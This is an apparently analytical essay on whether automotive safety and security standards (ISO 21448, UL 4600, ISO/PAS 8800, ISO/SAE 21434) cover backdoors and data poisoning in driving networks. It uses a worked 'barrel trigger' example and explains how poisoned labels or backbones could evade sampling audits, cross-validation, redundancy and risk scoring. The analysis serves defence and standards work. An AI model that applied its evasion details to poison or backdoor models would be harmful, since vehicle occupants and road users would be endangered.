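Deliberate planting matters because ISO 21448 excludes cybersecurity threats from its scope, though the scope clause doesn't explain this exclusion further. It also excludes deliberate actions that clearly violate the system's intended use, which ISO calls feature abuse. The standard covers reasonably foreseeable misuse, such as a driver switching on a motorway function in a city, but its definition of misuse leaves out deliberate alterations of the system and use intended to cause harm. The scope statement of the provisional 2019 version was less explicit. It excluded faults covered by ISO 26262 and hazards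 from the technology itself, such as eye damage from a laser, but did not mention cybersecurity in the same sentence.

The exclusion is clear, but whether it covers a backdoor is less so. A table in the introduction to ISO 21448 assigns each cause of hazardous events to a standard. An "attack exploiting vehicle security vulnerabilities" goes to ISO/SAE 21434, and the functional insufficiencies of AI-based algorithms go to ISO 21448. A backdoor could fit either row, since an annotator can plant one through false labels without exploiting any vulnerability in the vehicle. The broad wording of the scope clause suggests that ISO meant to leave backdoors out, but engineers who find an unexplained swerve can still treat it as a SOTIF problem until they learn that it was planted.

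Developers using ISO 21448 sort driving scenarios into four areas. The preview of the standard shows only the heading for this scheme, but published descriptions agree on what the scheme contains.

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Tested scenes that the system handles well | Scenes known to cause trouble, such as low sun on wet asphalt |
| Unknown | Untested scenes that the system would handle well | Untested scenes in which it would fail, including the one with the barrel |

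Developers handle known hazardous scenes by changing the system or restricting its use, for example by switching it off in heavy rain. They look for unknown ones through long test drives, simulation and analysis, and treat any they find as known. Some hazardous scenes will remain undiscovered, so they have to argue that the residual risk is acceptable.

They do this with an acceptance criterion, such as a maximum accident rate per kilometre, derived from traffic statistics. They then turn the criterion into a testable validation target, such as an endurance run of a certain number of hours without hazardous behaviour. Werling and colleagues suggest one lane-keeping failure per 1,000 hours as an example of an acceptable rate for a supervised system.

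### What a clean test record proves

Suppose a maker tests a network on *n* independent scenes from ordinary traffic and sees no failure. If the true failure rate is *p*, the probability of such a clean record is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this probability falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.0, and statisticians call this the rule of three. With ten million scenes, the maker can claim with 95% confidence that the network fails in fewer than three scenes per ten million. The scenes have to be independent, and a thousand consecutive video frames of the same stretch of road count as far fewer than a thousand independent scenes.

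If the barrel appears by chance in one scene in a billion, ten million test scenes have only about a 1% chance of containing it. The maker would need about three billion scenes for a 95% chance. A test car that encountered a new independent scene every second would take 116 days to cover ten million scenes and about 95 years to cover three billion.

The bound is still correct for ordinary traffic. If *q* is the share of scenes with the trigger, *a* the attack success rate and *b* the failure rate on all other scenes, then:

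*p* = (1 − *q*) × *b* + *q* × *a*

In the barrel example, where *q* is one in a billion and *a* is 94%, the backdoor adds about 0.00000000094 to the failure rate. The bound from ten million clean scenes is more than 300 times larger, so a backdoored network can easily meet it.

The test estimated *p* for one value of *q*, which the attacker can change. When a car passes a barrel that the attacker has placed, *q* is 1 and the probability that the car fails by trying to swerve is 94%, about three million times the bound. More ordinary driving would tighten the bound but would not change the 94%. An acceptance criterion per kilometre has the same weakness, because it averages over roads on which the barrel almost never appears.

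ISO 21448 also requires work after release, including monitoring vehicles in use. This monitoring might stop an attacker from using a backdoor against the rest of the fleet, if someone connects the first swerve to the barrel in time.

### What UL 4600 adds

In the United States, makers of self-driving vehicles can also use ANSI/UL 4600. ULSE's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2022) covers vehicles that drive without human supervision, so an ordinary lane-keeping assistant falls outside it. In June 2026, the American National Standards Institute (ANSI) still listed the March 2023 edition as the most recent.

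UL 4600 requires a safety case, which is a structured assurance argument, backed by evidence, that the remaining risk is acceptable. It also lists "prompt elements" that developers need to consider in that case. ULSE describes these lists as incomplete and expects design teams to add to them.

An undated extract on GlobalSpec, a catalogue of standards, lists the effects of "inaccurate, incorrect, incomplete, or biased data", with machine-learning training data as one example. The wording applies regardless of intent, so the false "hard left" labels would count as incorrect data whether an annotator wrote them by mistake or for a bribe. Clean-label poisoning fits less well, because each label is correct and the problem is which images the attacker chose to supply.

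UL 4600 covers malicious acts only in part. The same extract mentions "accidental and malicious physical acts", which would include someone putting a barrel at the roadside. Tampering with a dataset is not a physical act in the same sense and would probably come under information security. ULSE leaves the details of information security out of scope, apart from a general requirement for a Security Plan and some prompt elements specific to autonomous vehicles. According to Pavlitska and colleagues, the standard also explicitly identifies adversarial vulnerabilities. A developer could address these by testing with stickers on road signs and still miss a backdoor.

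Much therefore depends on who examines the safety case. Underwriters Laboratories states that UL 4600 sets no pass/fail criteria and no acceptable level of risk. The standard does require an independent assessor, who may work for the developer's company. In *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*, a principal contributor to the standard describes the assessor's job as primarily auditing whether the safety case is complete and traceable. Such an auditor should notice if the developers omit the source of their training data, but detecting false supplier records would take a different kind of inspection.

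UL 4600 is easier to check than the ISO texts because UL lets anyone who registers read it online for free. Underwriters Laboratories' *UL 4600 Voting Version December 2019* (2019) is also free to download and is nearly identical to the first edition.

### Can redundancy contain a backdoor?

Safety engineers might reply that they never rely on a single component. The redundancy they add to handle ordinary faults may also limit a backdoor. An example from Werling and colleagues allows an estimate of how much, although its figures are illustrative and don't come from a real car.

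A camera, a lidar and a radar each look for pedestrians, and the car brakes if at least two of them detect one. In 1,000 encounters, the sensors miss 0, 1 and 2 pedestrians. The team estimates their miss rates at 1/1,002, 2/1,002 and 3/1,002, using a method that never returns exactly zero. If the sensors fail independently, the probability that the car does not brake is:

*p* = *p*₁*p*₂ + *p*₁*p*₃ + *p*₂*p*₃ − 2*p*₁*p*₂*p*₃ ≈ 0.000011

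The team would need about 100,000 stops without a failure to reach the same estimate by testing the whole car as a black box.

Suppose an attacker has planted a backdoor in the network behind the first sensor, so that it misses the pedestrian in 94% of scenes with the trigger. With *p*₁ = 0.94, redundancy reduces the probability of not braking from 94% to about 0.5%, which is still about 400 times the design figure. If the second network has the same backdoor, the probability is about 88%, and the third sensor, which has no backdoor, hardly helps.

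The benefit of redundancy depends on whether the channels remain independent under attack. Using different types of sensor gives some protection, since a pattern that works on a camera may be invisible to radar. But one contractor may label the camera and lidar recordings together, and two networks may come from the same supplier or start from the same pre-trained backbone. ISO 26262 lets developers divide a strict requirement between redundant elements and develop each to a lower ASIL, provided that the elements are independent. Elements that learned from the same poisoned data are not independent, and the lower ASIL means each has also had less scrutiny.

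Redundant sensors also do not protect against a backdoor in the driving policy, which can choose a dangerous action even when the car perceives the road accurately. A simple check on the policy's output works better against this. The steering limiter, for example, has no training data to poison, but it only stops extreme commands. It would not catch a failure to brake for a pedestrian, because the command itself is not unusual. A check for that failure would need its own evidence that the pedestrian is there. At Level 3 and above, designers also cannot count on an attentive driver to correct what the limiter lets through.

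Engineers already use dependent failure analysis to look for single causes, such as a common power supply, that could disable several supposedly independent elements. ISO added guidance on this analysis in 2018. A maker could add the labelling contractor, the backbone and the compression program to the list of causes. The public previews of Parts 2 and 8 contain no requirement to do so.

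## How does ISO/PAS 8800 deal with corrupted training data and models?

ISO/PAS 8800 has a clause on training data, so it deals more directly than ISO 26262 or ISO 21448 with the steps where poisoning happens. But its public parts never mention an attacker. A team that followed the standard carefully would probably find poisoned images with false labels, though it might take them for ordinary mistakes, and would probably miss poisoned images with correct labels.

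The public evidence is the scope statement, the free preview, an August 2024 draft with a more detailed contents list, and papers by engineers who have worked with the specification. These sources do not show whether the full text discusses data poisoning, adversarial examples or ISO/SAE 21434. The clause headings do show what each clause is about, and so what a conscientious team would plausibly produce under it.

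### Scope

ISO/PAS 8800 covers undesired safety-related vehicle behaviour that results from "output insufficiencies, systematic errors and random hardware errors" of AI elements, such as a trained model. An output insufficiency is, roughly, an output that is not good enough for the task even though nothing has broken. A swerve that an attacker planted in the model fits this wording, which does not depend on who caused the behaviour. Unlike the scope statement of ISO 21448, that of ISO/PAS 8800 does not exclude cybersecurity threats.

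A company could still argue that the exclusion carries over. ISO describes the specification as a tailoring or extension of ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 for AI elements, and an extension normally keeps the limits of the original standard. However, ISO/PAS 8800 also applies where ISO 21448 does not, for example to an engine control unit that uses AI to optimise its performance.

ISO/PAS 8800 does not cover hazard analysis. For a lane-keeping network, for example, other teams working under ISO 26262, ISO 21448 or a more specific document decide that leaving the lane is a hazard and set the network's safety requirements. The AI team then has to show that the network meets them.

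ISO/PAS 8800 does not prescribe how to deal with corrupted training data or models. ISO writes that AI applications are too varied, and the technology is changing too fast, for detailed requirements that would guarantee an acceptably low risk. Each project therefore builds its own assurance argument. A team can cover poisoning in that argument, but if it doesn't think of poisoning, there may be no requirement that brings it up.

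### False labels in the dataset

The clause on data describes a dataset life cycle consisting of safety analysis, requirements, design, implementation, verification, validation and maintenance. In the final edition, safety analysis takes up about six pages and verification about one.

For the lane-keeping network, an honest team would first list the ways the data could lead to dangerous steering, such as too few night images or wrong labels on bends. It would then set requirements to address these problems, such as a minimum number of wet-road images and a limit of 2% on wrong labels. Once the images were collected and labelled, the team would check them against the requirements.

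Take the earlier dataset of 100,000 honest images and 500 falsely labelled barrel images. The team draws 600 images at random and has a second annotator label them again. The chance that the sample includes at least one barrel image is:

1 − (1 − 500/100,500)^600 ≈ 95%

So the check very probably finds some of the attack's barrel images, three on average. But if 1% of the ordinary labels are also wrong, the sample contains about six accidental errors as well. Nine wrong labels in 600 is 1.5%, which is within the limit, so the dataset passes. The team might correct those nine labels and leave the other 497 barrel images in place.

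Someone who compared the nine images would probably notice that three show the same odd barrel and the same wrong answer. A team that only counts its errors would miss this pattern. Counting also offers little protection because the attacks need so few images. Han and colleagues misled lane detectors by poisoning 20 of 3,626 images, or 0.55%. A 1% limit on wrong labels would have allowed 36 in that dataset.

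The attacker may also know the limit, because a manufacturer that outsources labelling has to tell the contractor what quality it will accept, usually in the contract. If the limit is 2% and the ordinary error rate is 1%, a dishonest annotator could falsify roughly 1,000 of 100,000 labels without exceeding the limit.

### Correct labels and missing images

Checking labels does not detect clean-label poisoning, because the second annotator agrees with every label, however large the sample. The attacker's footage of left-hand bends might even help the dataset meet its target for bends.

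The remaining clue is that the barrel appears only on left-hand bends, and a team would notice this only if it were counting barrels. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025) reports that large automotive datasets usually specify minimum numbers of distinct objects, traffic lights and signs, along with country, weather, lighting and type of road. Such a list is unlikely to include roadside clutter, and the attacker can choose any object it leaves out.

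The image-shrinking attack of Han and colleagues is easier to catch, because a team only has to inspect the images as the network receives them. This takes little effort, but an engineer worried only about careless annotators has no particular reason to do it.

Counting images works better against poisoning that removes data, which Wooderson and colleagues include in their description of the attack in an article for HORIBA. If someone deleted most of the night images, the team would notice because the dataset would miss its target for night driving. But the team would notice the loss of every image of a cyclist towing a trailer only if it had asked for such images.

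Abbaspour and colleagues at the chip maker Qualcomm propose a way to put the data clause into practice. They look for hazards from "dataset insufficiencies" and turn the desired properties of a dataset into measurable requirements and performance indicators. They say existing standards give only high-level guidance. Measurable requirements should make it harder for a careless supplier to pass, but an indicator that averages over the whole dataset has the same weakness against an attacker as the 2% limit.

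### Labelling software and other tools

In many current pipelines, software does most of the labelling. Abbaspour and colleagues describe a process in which models label lanes, signs and other objects, automated quality checks follow, and human experts verify complex scenes.

An attacker could corrupt the labels without bribing an annotator by planting a backdoor in the labelling model, which would then output "hard left" whenever the barrel appeared. If the automated check used a second model built on the same backbone, that model might well produce the same false label, so the check would miss it. Comparing a sample of the labels with labels written by people would expose the error, provided the sample included the barrel.

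According to its scope statement, ISO/PAS 8800 gives no specific guidelines for software tools that use AI methods and does not cover the development of AI elements that are not part of the vehicle, although developers may use it as a reference where no other guidance exists. A labelling model falls into both categories. Its developers can therefore ignore ISO/PAS 8800 without contradicting it, even though the model influences the vehicle about as much as the steering network does.

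The clause on confidence in development frameworks and software tools still applies to the team that uses the labelling model. For each tool, an honest team would probably record the version, its known defects and its results on tests with known answers. This could expose a faulty or crudely altered training library but, like the tool clause in ISO 26262, would not expose poisoned data.

Pre-trained models raise a similar difficulty. An annex of guidance in ISO's August 2024 draft has a heading for transfer learning, the reuse of a model trained for another task, under "Training safety measures", next to robust learning and data augmentation. ISO therefore seems to treat reuse mainly as a way to improve safety, which it often is. But Zhou and colleagues found that a supplied model can also contain a backdoor that survives the buyer's fine-tuning.

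### Tests, causes and the assurance argument

Under the clause on verification and validation, a team tests the network much as developers do under ISO 21448, so the tests can also miss a trigger that never appears in the test set. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (Skoglund, Warg and colleagues, 2025) lists test methods that suit AI systems, some of which do more than count errors on ordinary images. One uses the model's internals to search for inputs that make it fail. This search might produce something like the trigger, but it might equally produce a meaningless pattern that also fools clean networks.

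Cross-validation, another of their methods, can score a backdoor's output as correct. The team splits the dataset into, say, five parts, trains on four and tests on the fifth, and repeats this until it has tested on every part. With a random split, each part contains about 100 of the 500 barrel images. The network has trained on the other 400, so it turns hard left in the test, which counts as correct because the label is also "hard left".

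The method becomes useful if the team splits the data by supplier. The network that has never seen the dishonest supplier's images will steer normally past the barrel, so its output will differ from all 500 labels. Clean-label poisoning would be harder to expose this way, because its labels are correct and a network trained without the poisoned images would match them.

The specification is more helpful if someone does see the network swerve, because it contains a causal model of how errors arise in AI systems, with classes of root causes. Skoglund and colleagues explain that after a failed test, the team looks for problems in the requirements, the dataset or the model design, and then decides how to prevent or control them. In the barrel case, the team would trace the swerve back to the learned association, and then to the 500 labels.

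An engineer could complete that analysis, correct the labels and close the case without asking who wrote them. That would be enough for an honest mistake, but after an attack the same contractor would still be labelling images and might use a different trigger in the next batch.

The assurance argument is probably the best place to raise that question. For the lane-keeping network, the team might claim that at most 2% of the labels are wrong and offer the audit of 600 images as evidence. ISO's draft includes examples of "assurance claim points", which support an assumption, an inference or a piece of evidence. The team could use one to explain why it trusts the audit. If the labelling firm drew the sample, the audit is only as reliable as the firm. A good assessor would object even without suspecting sabotage, because people tend to be lenient with their own work.

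### A battery estimator as a worked case

Skoglund and colleagues, at the Swedish research institute RISE, applied ISO 26262 and ISO/PAS 8800 together to a network that estimates how full an electric car's battery is (its state of charge). If the estimate is too low, the car may overcharge the battery and, in the worst case, cause it to overheat uncontrollably.

The team first assigned the network to ISO/PAS 8800 and kept conventional parts, such as the code that prepares the inputs, under ISO 26262. A simple monitor without AI reads the voltage and temperature and can block dangerous estimates from the network. The team calls this arrangement a safety cage.

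Next, they took the usual sensor failure modes from ISO 26262, such as a stuck signal, and worked out which ones the monitor handles and which remain with the network. For an AI-based estimator, they added two points to assess. The training data must be relevant, representative and as complete and error-free as possible, and it must stay valid as conditions change during the vehicle's life.

For test evidence, they forced single bits in the network's inputs to 0 or 1 and compared the estimates with those from unaltered data. Each of the three inputs (voltage, current and temperature) has 62 bits, which gives 372 cases. Voltage faults caused the largest errors. Forcing bits to 0 changed the temperature data more than the other inputs, but these temperature faults changed the estimates least. The team concluded that the network's internal weighting of its inputs makes its behaviour hard to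 predict from the data alone.

This is sensible evidence about broken sensors but almost no evidence about a backdoor. The network reads 900 numbers for each estimate (300 time steps of three signals), and an attacker could use almost any pattern in them as a trigger. For example, a rigged charging station might produce a particular ripple in the current, unlike any of the 372 cases, that makes the network report 60% when the battery is nearly full.

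The monitor would be more useful because, like the steering limiter, it can block a dangerous output whatever the cause. Skoglund and colleagues warn, however, that unless the monitor can intervene in every failure mode, the network keeps some responsibility for safety. A backdoor that strands a car by overstating its remaining charge might stay within the monitor's limits.

The team used a pre-trained model and code from the developers of an earlier system. The model had been trained on six discharge cycles from a public battery dataset. The paper describes no check of whether anyone had altered the model or the code. That is reasonable for a demonstration, since the network won't be used in a vehicle, but a manufacturer that used the paper as a template would have well-organized documents without any evidence about the provenance of its weights.

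BSI, the British standards body, has also published a use case that goes through the specification's objectives, requirements and work products and includes a chapter on data.

### After release

The specification also has a clause on operation, with headings for field data collection, field risk evaluation, and model retraining, revalidation, reapproval and redeployment. Many makers already update their networks in a loop that Abbaspour and colleagues call a data flywheel, in which software flags wrong predictions from cars in use and annotators relabel those scenes for retraining.

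The loop could catch a backdoor after its first use. If a driver pulls the car back from a swerve at the barrel, such software can flag the difference between the driver's steering and the network's. An annotator then labels the scene "straight on". However, the retrained network would learn from one image with the right label and 500 with the wrong one, unless somebody searched the old data for barrels.

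The loop also gives attackers a new way to corrupt the training data. Anyone can stage a scene in front of customers' cars and hope that the software selects it for training. There is too much data for people to review all of it. Abbaspour and colleagues report that Tesla's system had taken in more than 9 billion miles of supervised driving by early 2026.

Revalidation would normally repeat the tests from the first release, perhaps with some new scenes. A poisoned update would pass them for the same reason a poisoned first version would.

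### Automated driving and ISO/TS 5083

ISO/TS 5083, a separate ISO technical specification for vehicles that drive themselves, was still a draft when ISO/PAS 8800 appeared in December 2024 and was published in 2025. ISO lists it as one of the documents under which developers can do the vehicle-level hazard analysis. Annex B of ISO/TS 5083 applies ISO/PAS 8800 to automated driving systems, so developers of these systems would find the same data life cycle and reasoning about errors there.

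Werling and colleagues point out that ISO/PAS 8800 assumes someone has already broken down the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into error rates for the AI component. They argue that ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 do not provide this breakdown for systems at Level 3 and above, and that ISO/PAS 8800 does not fix the problem.

Even for a supervised lane-keeping system, it is not simple to turn a target failure rate into a limit on the network's errors. The example target is one failure per 1,000 hours, during which a camera taking ten images a second produces 36 million images. A network that steers within tolerance on 98% of them would get 720,000 wrong, but most of those errors would do no harm because the next image corrects them. The number of errors the network may make therefore depends on how they cluster. A backdoor causes the worst clustering because the barrel that triggers it stays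 in view for many images in a row.

A developer could require a limit on consecutive errors as well as on the total. This would describe the danger better, for both accidental and planted faults, but it would not help anyone find the barrel.

### The interface with cybersecurity

The introduction to ISO/PAS 8800 has a table showing how the document relates to ISO 26262, ISO 21448, ISO/TS 5083, a vocabulary of AI terms and ISO/IEC TR 5469, a general report on AI in safety functions. The table omits ISO/SAE 21434. The clause on interactions with other work is about "system-level safety activities", and no heading covers an exchange with a security team. Any such exchange would therefore have to come from the communication requirements in ISO 26262 and ISO/SAE 21434.

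The same gap exists in how teams derive requirements. According to *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026), ISO/PAS 8800 recommends drawing them from functional requirements, the safety requirements given to the AI system, the definition of its input space, its safety properties, safety analyses and weaknesses found in operation. These sources don't include a security team's list of threats, though the people who write the safety analyses could include those threats if they talk to the security team.

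The AI team knows which suppliers contributed which images and which wrong outputs would be dangerous, while the security team knows how someone might compromise a supplier. When the audit turns up three barrels among nine errors, the AI team is likely to ask how common such errors are, but a security analyst would want to know who had access to those labels. Werling and colleagues warn more generally that overlaps between vehicle safety standards can leave gaps in responsibility at the edges. A suspicious label may well fall into such a gap.

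Some engineers will reasonably think that this matters little, because good data work catches poisoning without naming it. The scope statement defines the risk by the vehicle's behaviour, so intent is irrelevant. The audit of 600 images finds false labels whether the annotator made them by mistake or on purpose, and the safety cage also works regardless of the cause. A team that followed every clause carefully would be much harder to attack than one that skipped them.

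The objection to these checks is that they assume errors are unintentional. Checking a random sample against an error tolerance works well when mistakes are scattered across a dataset and no one is trying to stay below the limit. Skoglund and colleagues define robustness as safe operation under "expected variations and disturbances", but an attacker looks for a variation that nobody expects. Ansys, which sells engineering software, says the clause on development measures recommends them according to known errors and limitations. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) summarises the data duties as validating the quality and coverage of training and testing data, but both can still look excellent after a clean-label attack.

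The objection seems stronger. The indirect protection helps against a clumsy attacker who writes false labels, but it weakens quickly as the attacker learns how the team checks its data. It is weakest for pre-trained models, because a buyer who receives only weights has no dataset to audit.

ISO could narrow the gap without new research by adding a line to ISO/PAS 8800 that tells teams to consider deliberate corruption in the dataset safety analysis. Teams would then at least have to write an answer. A draft European standard on the cybersecurity of high-risk AI systems, prEN 18282, shows one way to word it. According to iTeh Standards' catalogue entry, *Artificial intelligence*, the draft covers measures to prevent, detect and respond to attacks on training data and on pre-trained components.

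### The revision

ISO has begun work that could add such a line. ISO's *New work items* (2026) records proposals from February 2026 to split the specification into parts. A catalogue entry for *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence — Part 2* (2026) shows that ISO planned this part as another provisional specification but abandoned that version on 16 March. By then it had received new proposals for full International Standards.

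| Project | Planned type | Subject | Latest recorded step |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAS 8800-2 | Provisional specification | General requirements | Proposed 10 February 2026, abandoned 16 March 2026 |
| ISO 8800-1 | International Standard | Definitions and concepts | Proposal received 3 March 2026 |
| ISO 8800-2 | International Standard | General requirements, AI safety life cycle | Proposal received 3 March 2026 |
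| ISO/TR 25016 | Technical report | Applying ISO/PAS 8800 to automotive use cases | Begun 2 June 2026 |
| ISO/TR 25026 | Technical report | Methods and metrics for evaluating AI safety | Begun 2 June 2026 |

ISO's *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1* (2026) proposes that the series cover undesired vehicle behaviour "due to AI errors", replacing the three kinds of error in the 2024 scope. Whether this includes backdoors will depend on how Part 1 defines an AI error. A definition based on the output alone would include them, while one based on development mistakes might leave them out.

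ISO's *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 2* (2026) is meant to set requirements that apply to any AI technology, with later parts adding detail for particular methods such as machine learning. Poisoning affects only components that learn from data, so Part 2 may leave it to a later part. No proposal for such a part was on record in March 2026, so poisoning could end up covered by neither.

The German standards body DIN lists the two technical reports under ISO's working group on safety and AI, in *Application of ISO PAS 8800 to automotive use cases* (2026) and *Methods and metrics for evaluating road vehicle AI safety* (2026). The report on metrics could make a practical difference if it included attack success rate alongside performance on clean data.

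ISO has published no timetable for the new parts, but many other standards proposed in the same month have 36-month timetables. On that schedule, the first parts would appear around 2029. Until then, manufacturers will work with the 2024 text.

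## How does ISO/SAE 21434 assess an attack on training data or a supplied model?

A security team can rate a poisoning attack with the threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA) in ISO/SAE 21434, but the result depends heavily on a few judgements. For the barrel attack, changing one disputed score lowers the risk value from 5, the highest, to 2. The standard covers only systems inside the vehicle, but labelling and training happen outside it.

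The fullest free source for the requirements that the official preview omits is *ISO/SAE 21434标准要求梳理及翻译* (Walker_Lee, 2025), a blog post that lists them in English with a Chinese translation. The post is unofficial, but it matches the preview word for word on the two requirements that appear in both. Two research papers from 2026 give example scores from the standard's informative annexes.

### The steps of a TARA

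A TARA starts from an item, the set of components that carries out one function of the vehicle. Here the item is the lane-keeping system, which consists of the camera, computer, network and steering.

The team identifies damage scenarios and assets. ISO/SAE defines a damage scenario as an adverse consequence that involves a vehicle or vehicle function and affects a road user, and an asset as an object that has value or contributes to value. In the barrel case, the damage scenario is that the car leaves its lane at speed and hits oncoming traffic. The weights are an asset, and the property to protect is their integrity.

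According to Walker_Lee's transcription, a threat scenario has to include the asset, the compromised property and the cause. In a label-poisoning attack, the asset is the model's weights, the compromised property is their integrity, and the cause is someone getting false labels into the training data.

The team then rates the impact of the damage scenario as severe, major, moderate or negligible for safety, finances, operation and privacy. The safety rating has to follow from the classification in ISO 26262. In *Model-Free Stealthy Attack on Vehicle Systems and Its Implications for ISO/SAE 21434*, ud din and Ahmed (2026) rated a sustained lane departure in a simulated lane-keeping system as severe and one shorter than a second as major.

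The team next identifies the attack paths, the deliberate actions that would bring about the threat scenario, and rates how feasible each one is, from very low to high. If several paths lead to the same scenario, the standard suggests using the highest rating.

Impact and feasibility together give a risk value from 1 to 5. In the standard's example matrix, a severe impact gives 5 if feasibility is high, 3 if it is low and 2 if it is very low.

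Finally, the team decides whether to avoid, reduce, share or retain the risk. The maker could avoid it by labelling every image itself, reduce it by having a second firm check the labels, or share it through a contract or insurance. If the maker shares the risk, or retains it because of an assumption such as "the labelling firm vets its staff", it must record this as a cybersecurity claim.

### Scoring the attacker's effort

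ISO/SAE 21434 recommends choosing among three approaches to rating how feasible an attack is. The most detailed, the attack-potential approach, adds up points for the effort an attack takes. *Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems* (Abouelnaga and Jakobs, 2023) traces this approach to ISO/IEC 18045, a standard for evaluating IT security. The points below are the example values in Annex G of ISO/SAE 21434, as given in *Automotive Hardware Attacks* (Breier and Hou, 2026).

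| Factor | Levels and points |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Up to 1 day 0; up to 1 week 1; up to 1 month 4; up to 6 months 17; longer 19 |
| Specialist expertise | Layman 0; proficient 3; expert 6; several experts 8 |
| Knowledge of the item | Public 0; restricted 3; confidential 7; strictly confidential 11 |
| Window of opportunity (access to the target) | Unlimited 0; easy 1; moderate 4; difficult 10 |
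| Equipment | Standard 0; specialised 4; bespoke 7; several bespoke kinds 9 |

More points mean a harder attack. A total of 0 to 13 gives high feasibility, 14 to 19 medium, 20 to 24 low, and 25 or more very low. The annex is informative, so a company may use other values.

### Two attacks on the lane-keeping network

Suppose one attacker bribes an annotator at the labelling contractor to label 500 images of barrels "hard left". Another plants the same trigger in a public backbone and uploads it as an improved version, which the maker downloads and fine-tunes. The scores here are illustrative, and a real team might reasonably choose others.

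| Factor | Bribed annotator | Backdoored backbone |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Up to 1 month: 4 | Up to 1 month: 4 |
| Specialist expertise | Proficient: 3 | Expert: 6 |
| Knowledge of the item | Restricted: 3 | Public: 0 |
| Window of opportunity | Easy: 1 | Unlimited: 0 |
| Equipment | Standard: 0 | Standard: 0 |
| Total | 11 | 10 |
| Feasibility | High | High |
| Risk value (severe impact) | 5 | 5 |

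An attack through a bribed annotator requires no more expertise than following a published method, such as that of Han and colleagues. The attacker also needs the labelling instructions, which the maker shares with its contractors but not with the public. Access is easy because the annotator opens the images as part of the job.

Backdooring the backbone takes more skill, because the backdoor has to survive the maker's fine-tuning. But the attacker needs no inside information or access to anyone's systems, and an ordinary computer with a good graphics card should be enough for a small backbone.

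The points measure the attacker's effort and leave out the chance that a particular car maker will download a particular model, which may be tiny. A team could stretch the window of opportunity to cover that chance, but that scale describes the attacker's access. The low chance per maker matters less if the attacker doesn't mind which maker downloads the model.

### How one disputed score changes the result

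Abouelnaga and Jakobs describe elapsed time as the time needed to identify the vulnerability and perform a successful attack. It isn't obvious how to apply this to poisoning. The bribed annotator may finish in three weeks, but the labels have no effect until the maker has trained, tested and released the network, perhaps a year later.

| What the analyst counts as elapsed time | Points | Total | Feasibility | Risk value |
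|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three weeks of planning and labelling | 4 | 11 | High | 5 |
| Four months, including the search for a corruptible annotator | 17 | 24 | Low | 3 |
| Everything up to the first swerve, over a year | 19 | 26 | Very low | 2 |

All of these analysts have done the arithmetic correctly. Counting only the attacker's working time seems the best reading, because the scores are meant to measure effort and waiting takes none. That still leaves the first two rows. The choice between them depends on how hard it is to find a corruptible annotator, and the maker probably has no data on that.

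The scale makes this worse because the score jumps from 4 to 17 once an attack takes more than a month. Breier and Hou found the same problem with attacks on vehicle hardware. One of their four examples, a fault induced with an electromagnetic pulse, can get any of the four feasibility ratings, depending on whether the method has been published and how much access the attacker has. They recommend scoring the attack for a follower who copies a published method, since vehicles can stay in service for well over a decade. Under that rule, the backbone attack would need only proficient skill once working code is public, which lowers its total from 10 to 7.

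ud din and Ahmed give an example closer to lane keeping. They simulated two attackers who falsify the car's reported position in its lane, one with the maker's confidential design data and one with only recorded network traffic. Both pushed the car about 1.25 metres off course. The first attacker scores 21 points, which is low feasibility, and the second scores 8, which is high. Seven of the 13 points' difference come from the knowledge factor, and the rest from time and skill. A team that assumed an attacker must have the design data would arrive at a risk value of 3 instead of 5 for the same harm.

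A disputed score matters most when the impact is less than severe. Suppose a steering limiter keeps the swerve short, so the team rates the impact as major. If feasibility is very low, the example matrix gives a risk value of 1. According to the transcription, the team may then skip part of the concept phase and all the clauses on product development and validation for that threat scenario. So an analyst who counted the year of waiting could remove poisoning from most of the project's security work.

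### The two simpler approaches

Some teams use a simpler approach that rates an attack only by where the attacker has to be. An attack over a network is rated high, one from an adjacent network is medium, one that needs local access is low, and one that needs physical access is very low.

The remaining approach uses the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which multiplies numbers for the attack vector (*V*), the complexity of the attack (*C*), the privileges it requires (*P*) and the involvement of a user (*U*):

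*E* = 8.22 × *V* × *C* × *P* × *U*

An *E* of 1.05 or less means very low feasibility. Breier and Hou point out that *V* is 0.20 for physical access, so *E* cannot exceed 0.91 even if every other factor favours the attacker. Under both approaches, every attack that needs physical access therefore rates very low.

The barrel attack's risk value therefore depends on which step the team treats as the main one. The annotator alters the labels over a network, which gives high feasibility and a risk value of 5. But someone also has to put a barrel at the roadside. If the team treats that as the main step and classes it as physical, the risk value is 2, although putting out a barrel is about the easiest part of the attack. Classing it as physical is doubtful, since nobody touches the car, but the standard's recommendation to use the "predominant attack vector" doesn't settle which step predominates.

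### Harm to a whole fleet

The risk value doesn't increase with the number of cars an attack can harm. ISO/SAE 21434 defines a damage scenario in terms of "a vehicle" and describes cybersecurity engineering from the perspective of a single item. Severe is also the highest impact rating, so a crash that happens in many places at once can't be rated above it.

One attacker might break into a parked car and replace the model weights in its computer, while another poisons the training data for a model that the maker installs in 200,000 cars. If both attacks are highly feasible and could kill someone, both get a risk value of 5, even though the second affects far more cars.

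This makes little difference for a risk value of 5, which a team will deal with anyway. It matters more for lower values, because a team that accepts a 3 for an attack on one car may, by the same rule, accept a 3 for an attack on 200,000 cars.

An older European scheme, EVITA, does make this distinction. Abouelnaga and Jakobs write that it rates life-threatening injuries 3 for safety if they occur in one vehicle and 4 if they occur in several. A company using ISO/SAE 21434 can get a similar effect by adding its own impact category, provided it justifies the addition.

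Breier and Hou account for scale differently, by asking whether an attacker could reuse the result of an attack on other vehicles, as with a secret key that every car shares. If so, and the impact is major or severe, they require test results before a team may claim that the attack is difficult. Model weights are the same in every car of a type, so they would easily meet the reuse condition. However, the method excludes supply-chain tampering, so a team would have to extend it to cover poisoned data.

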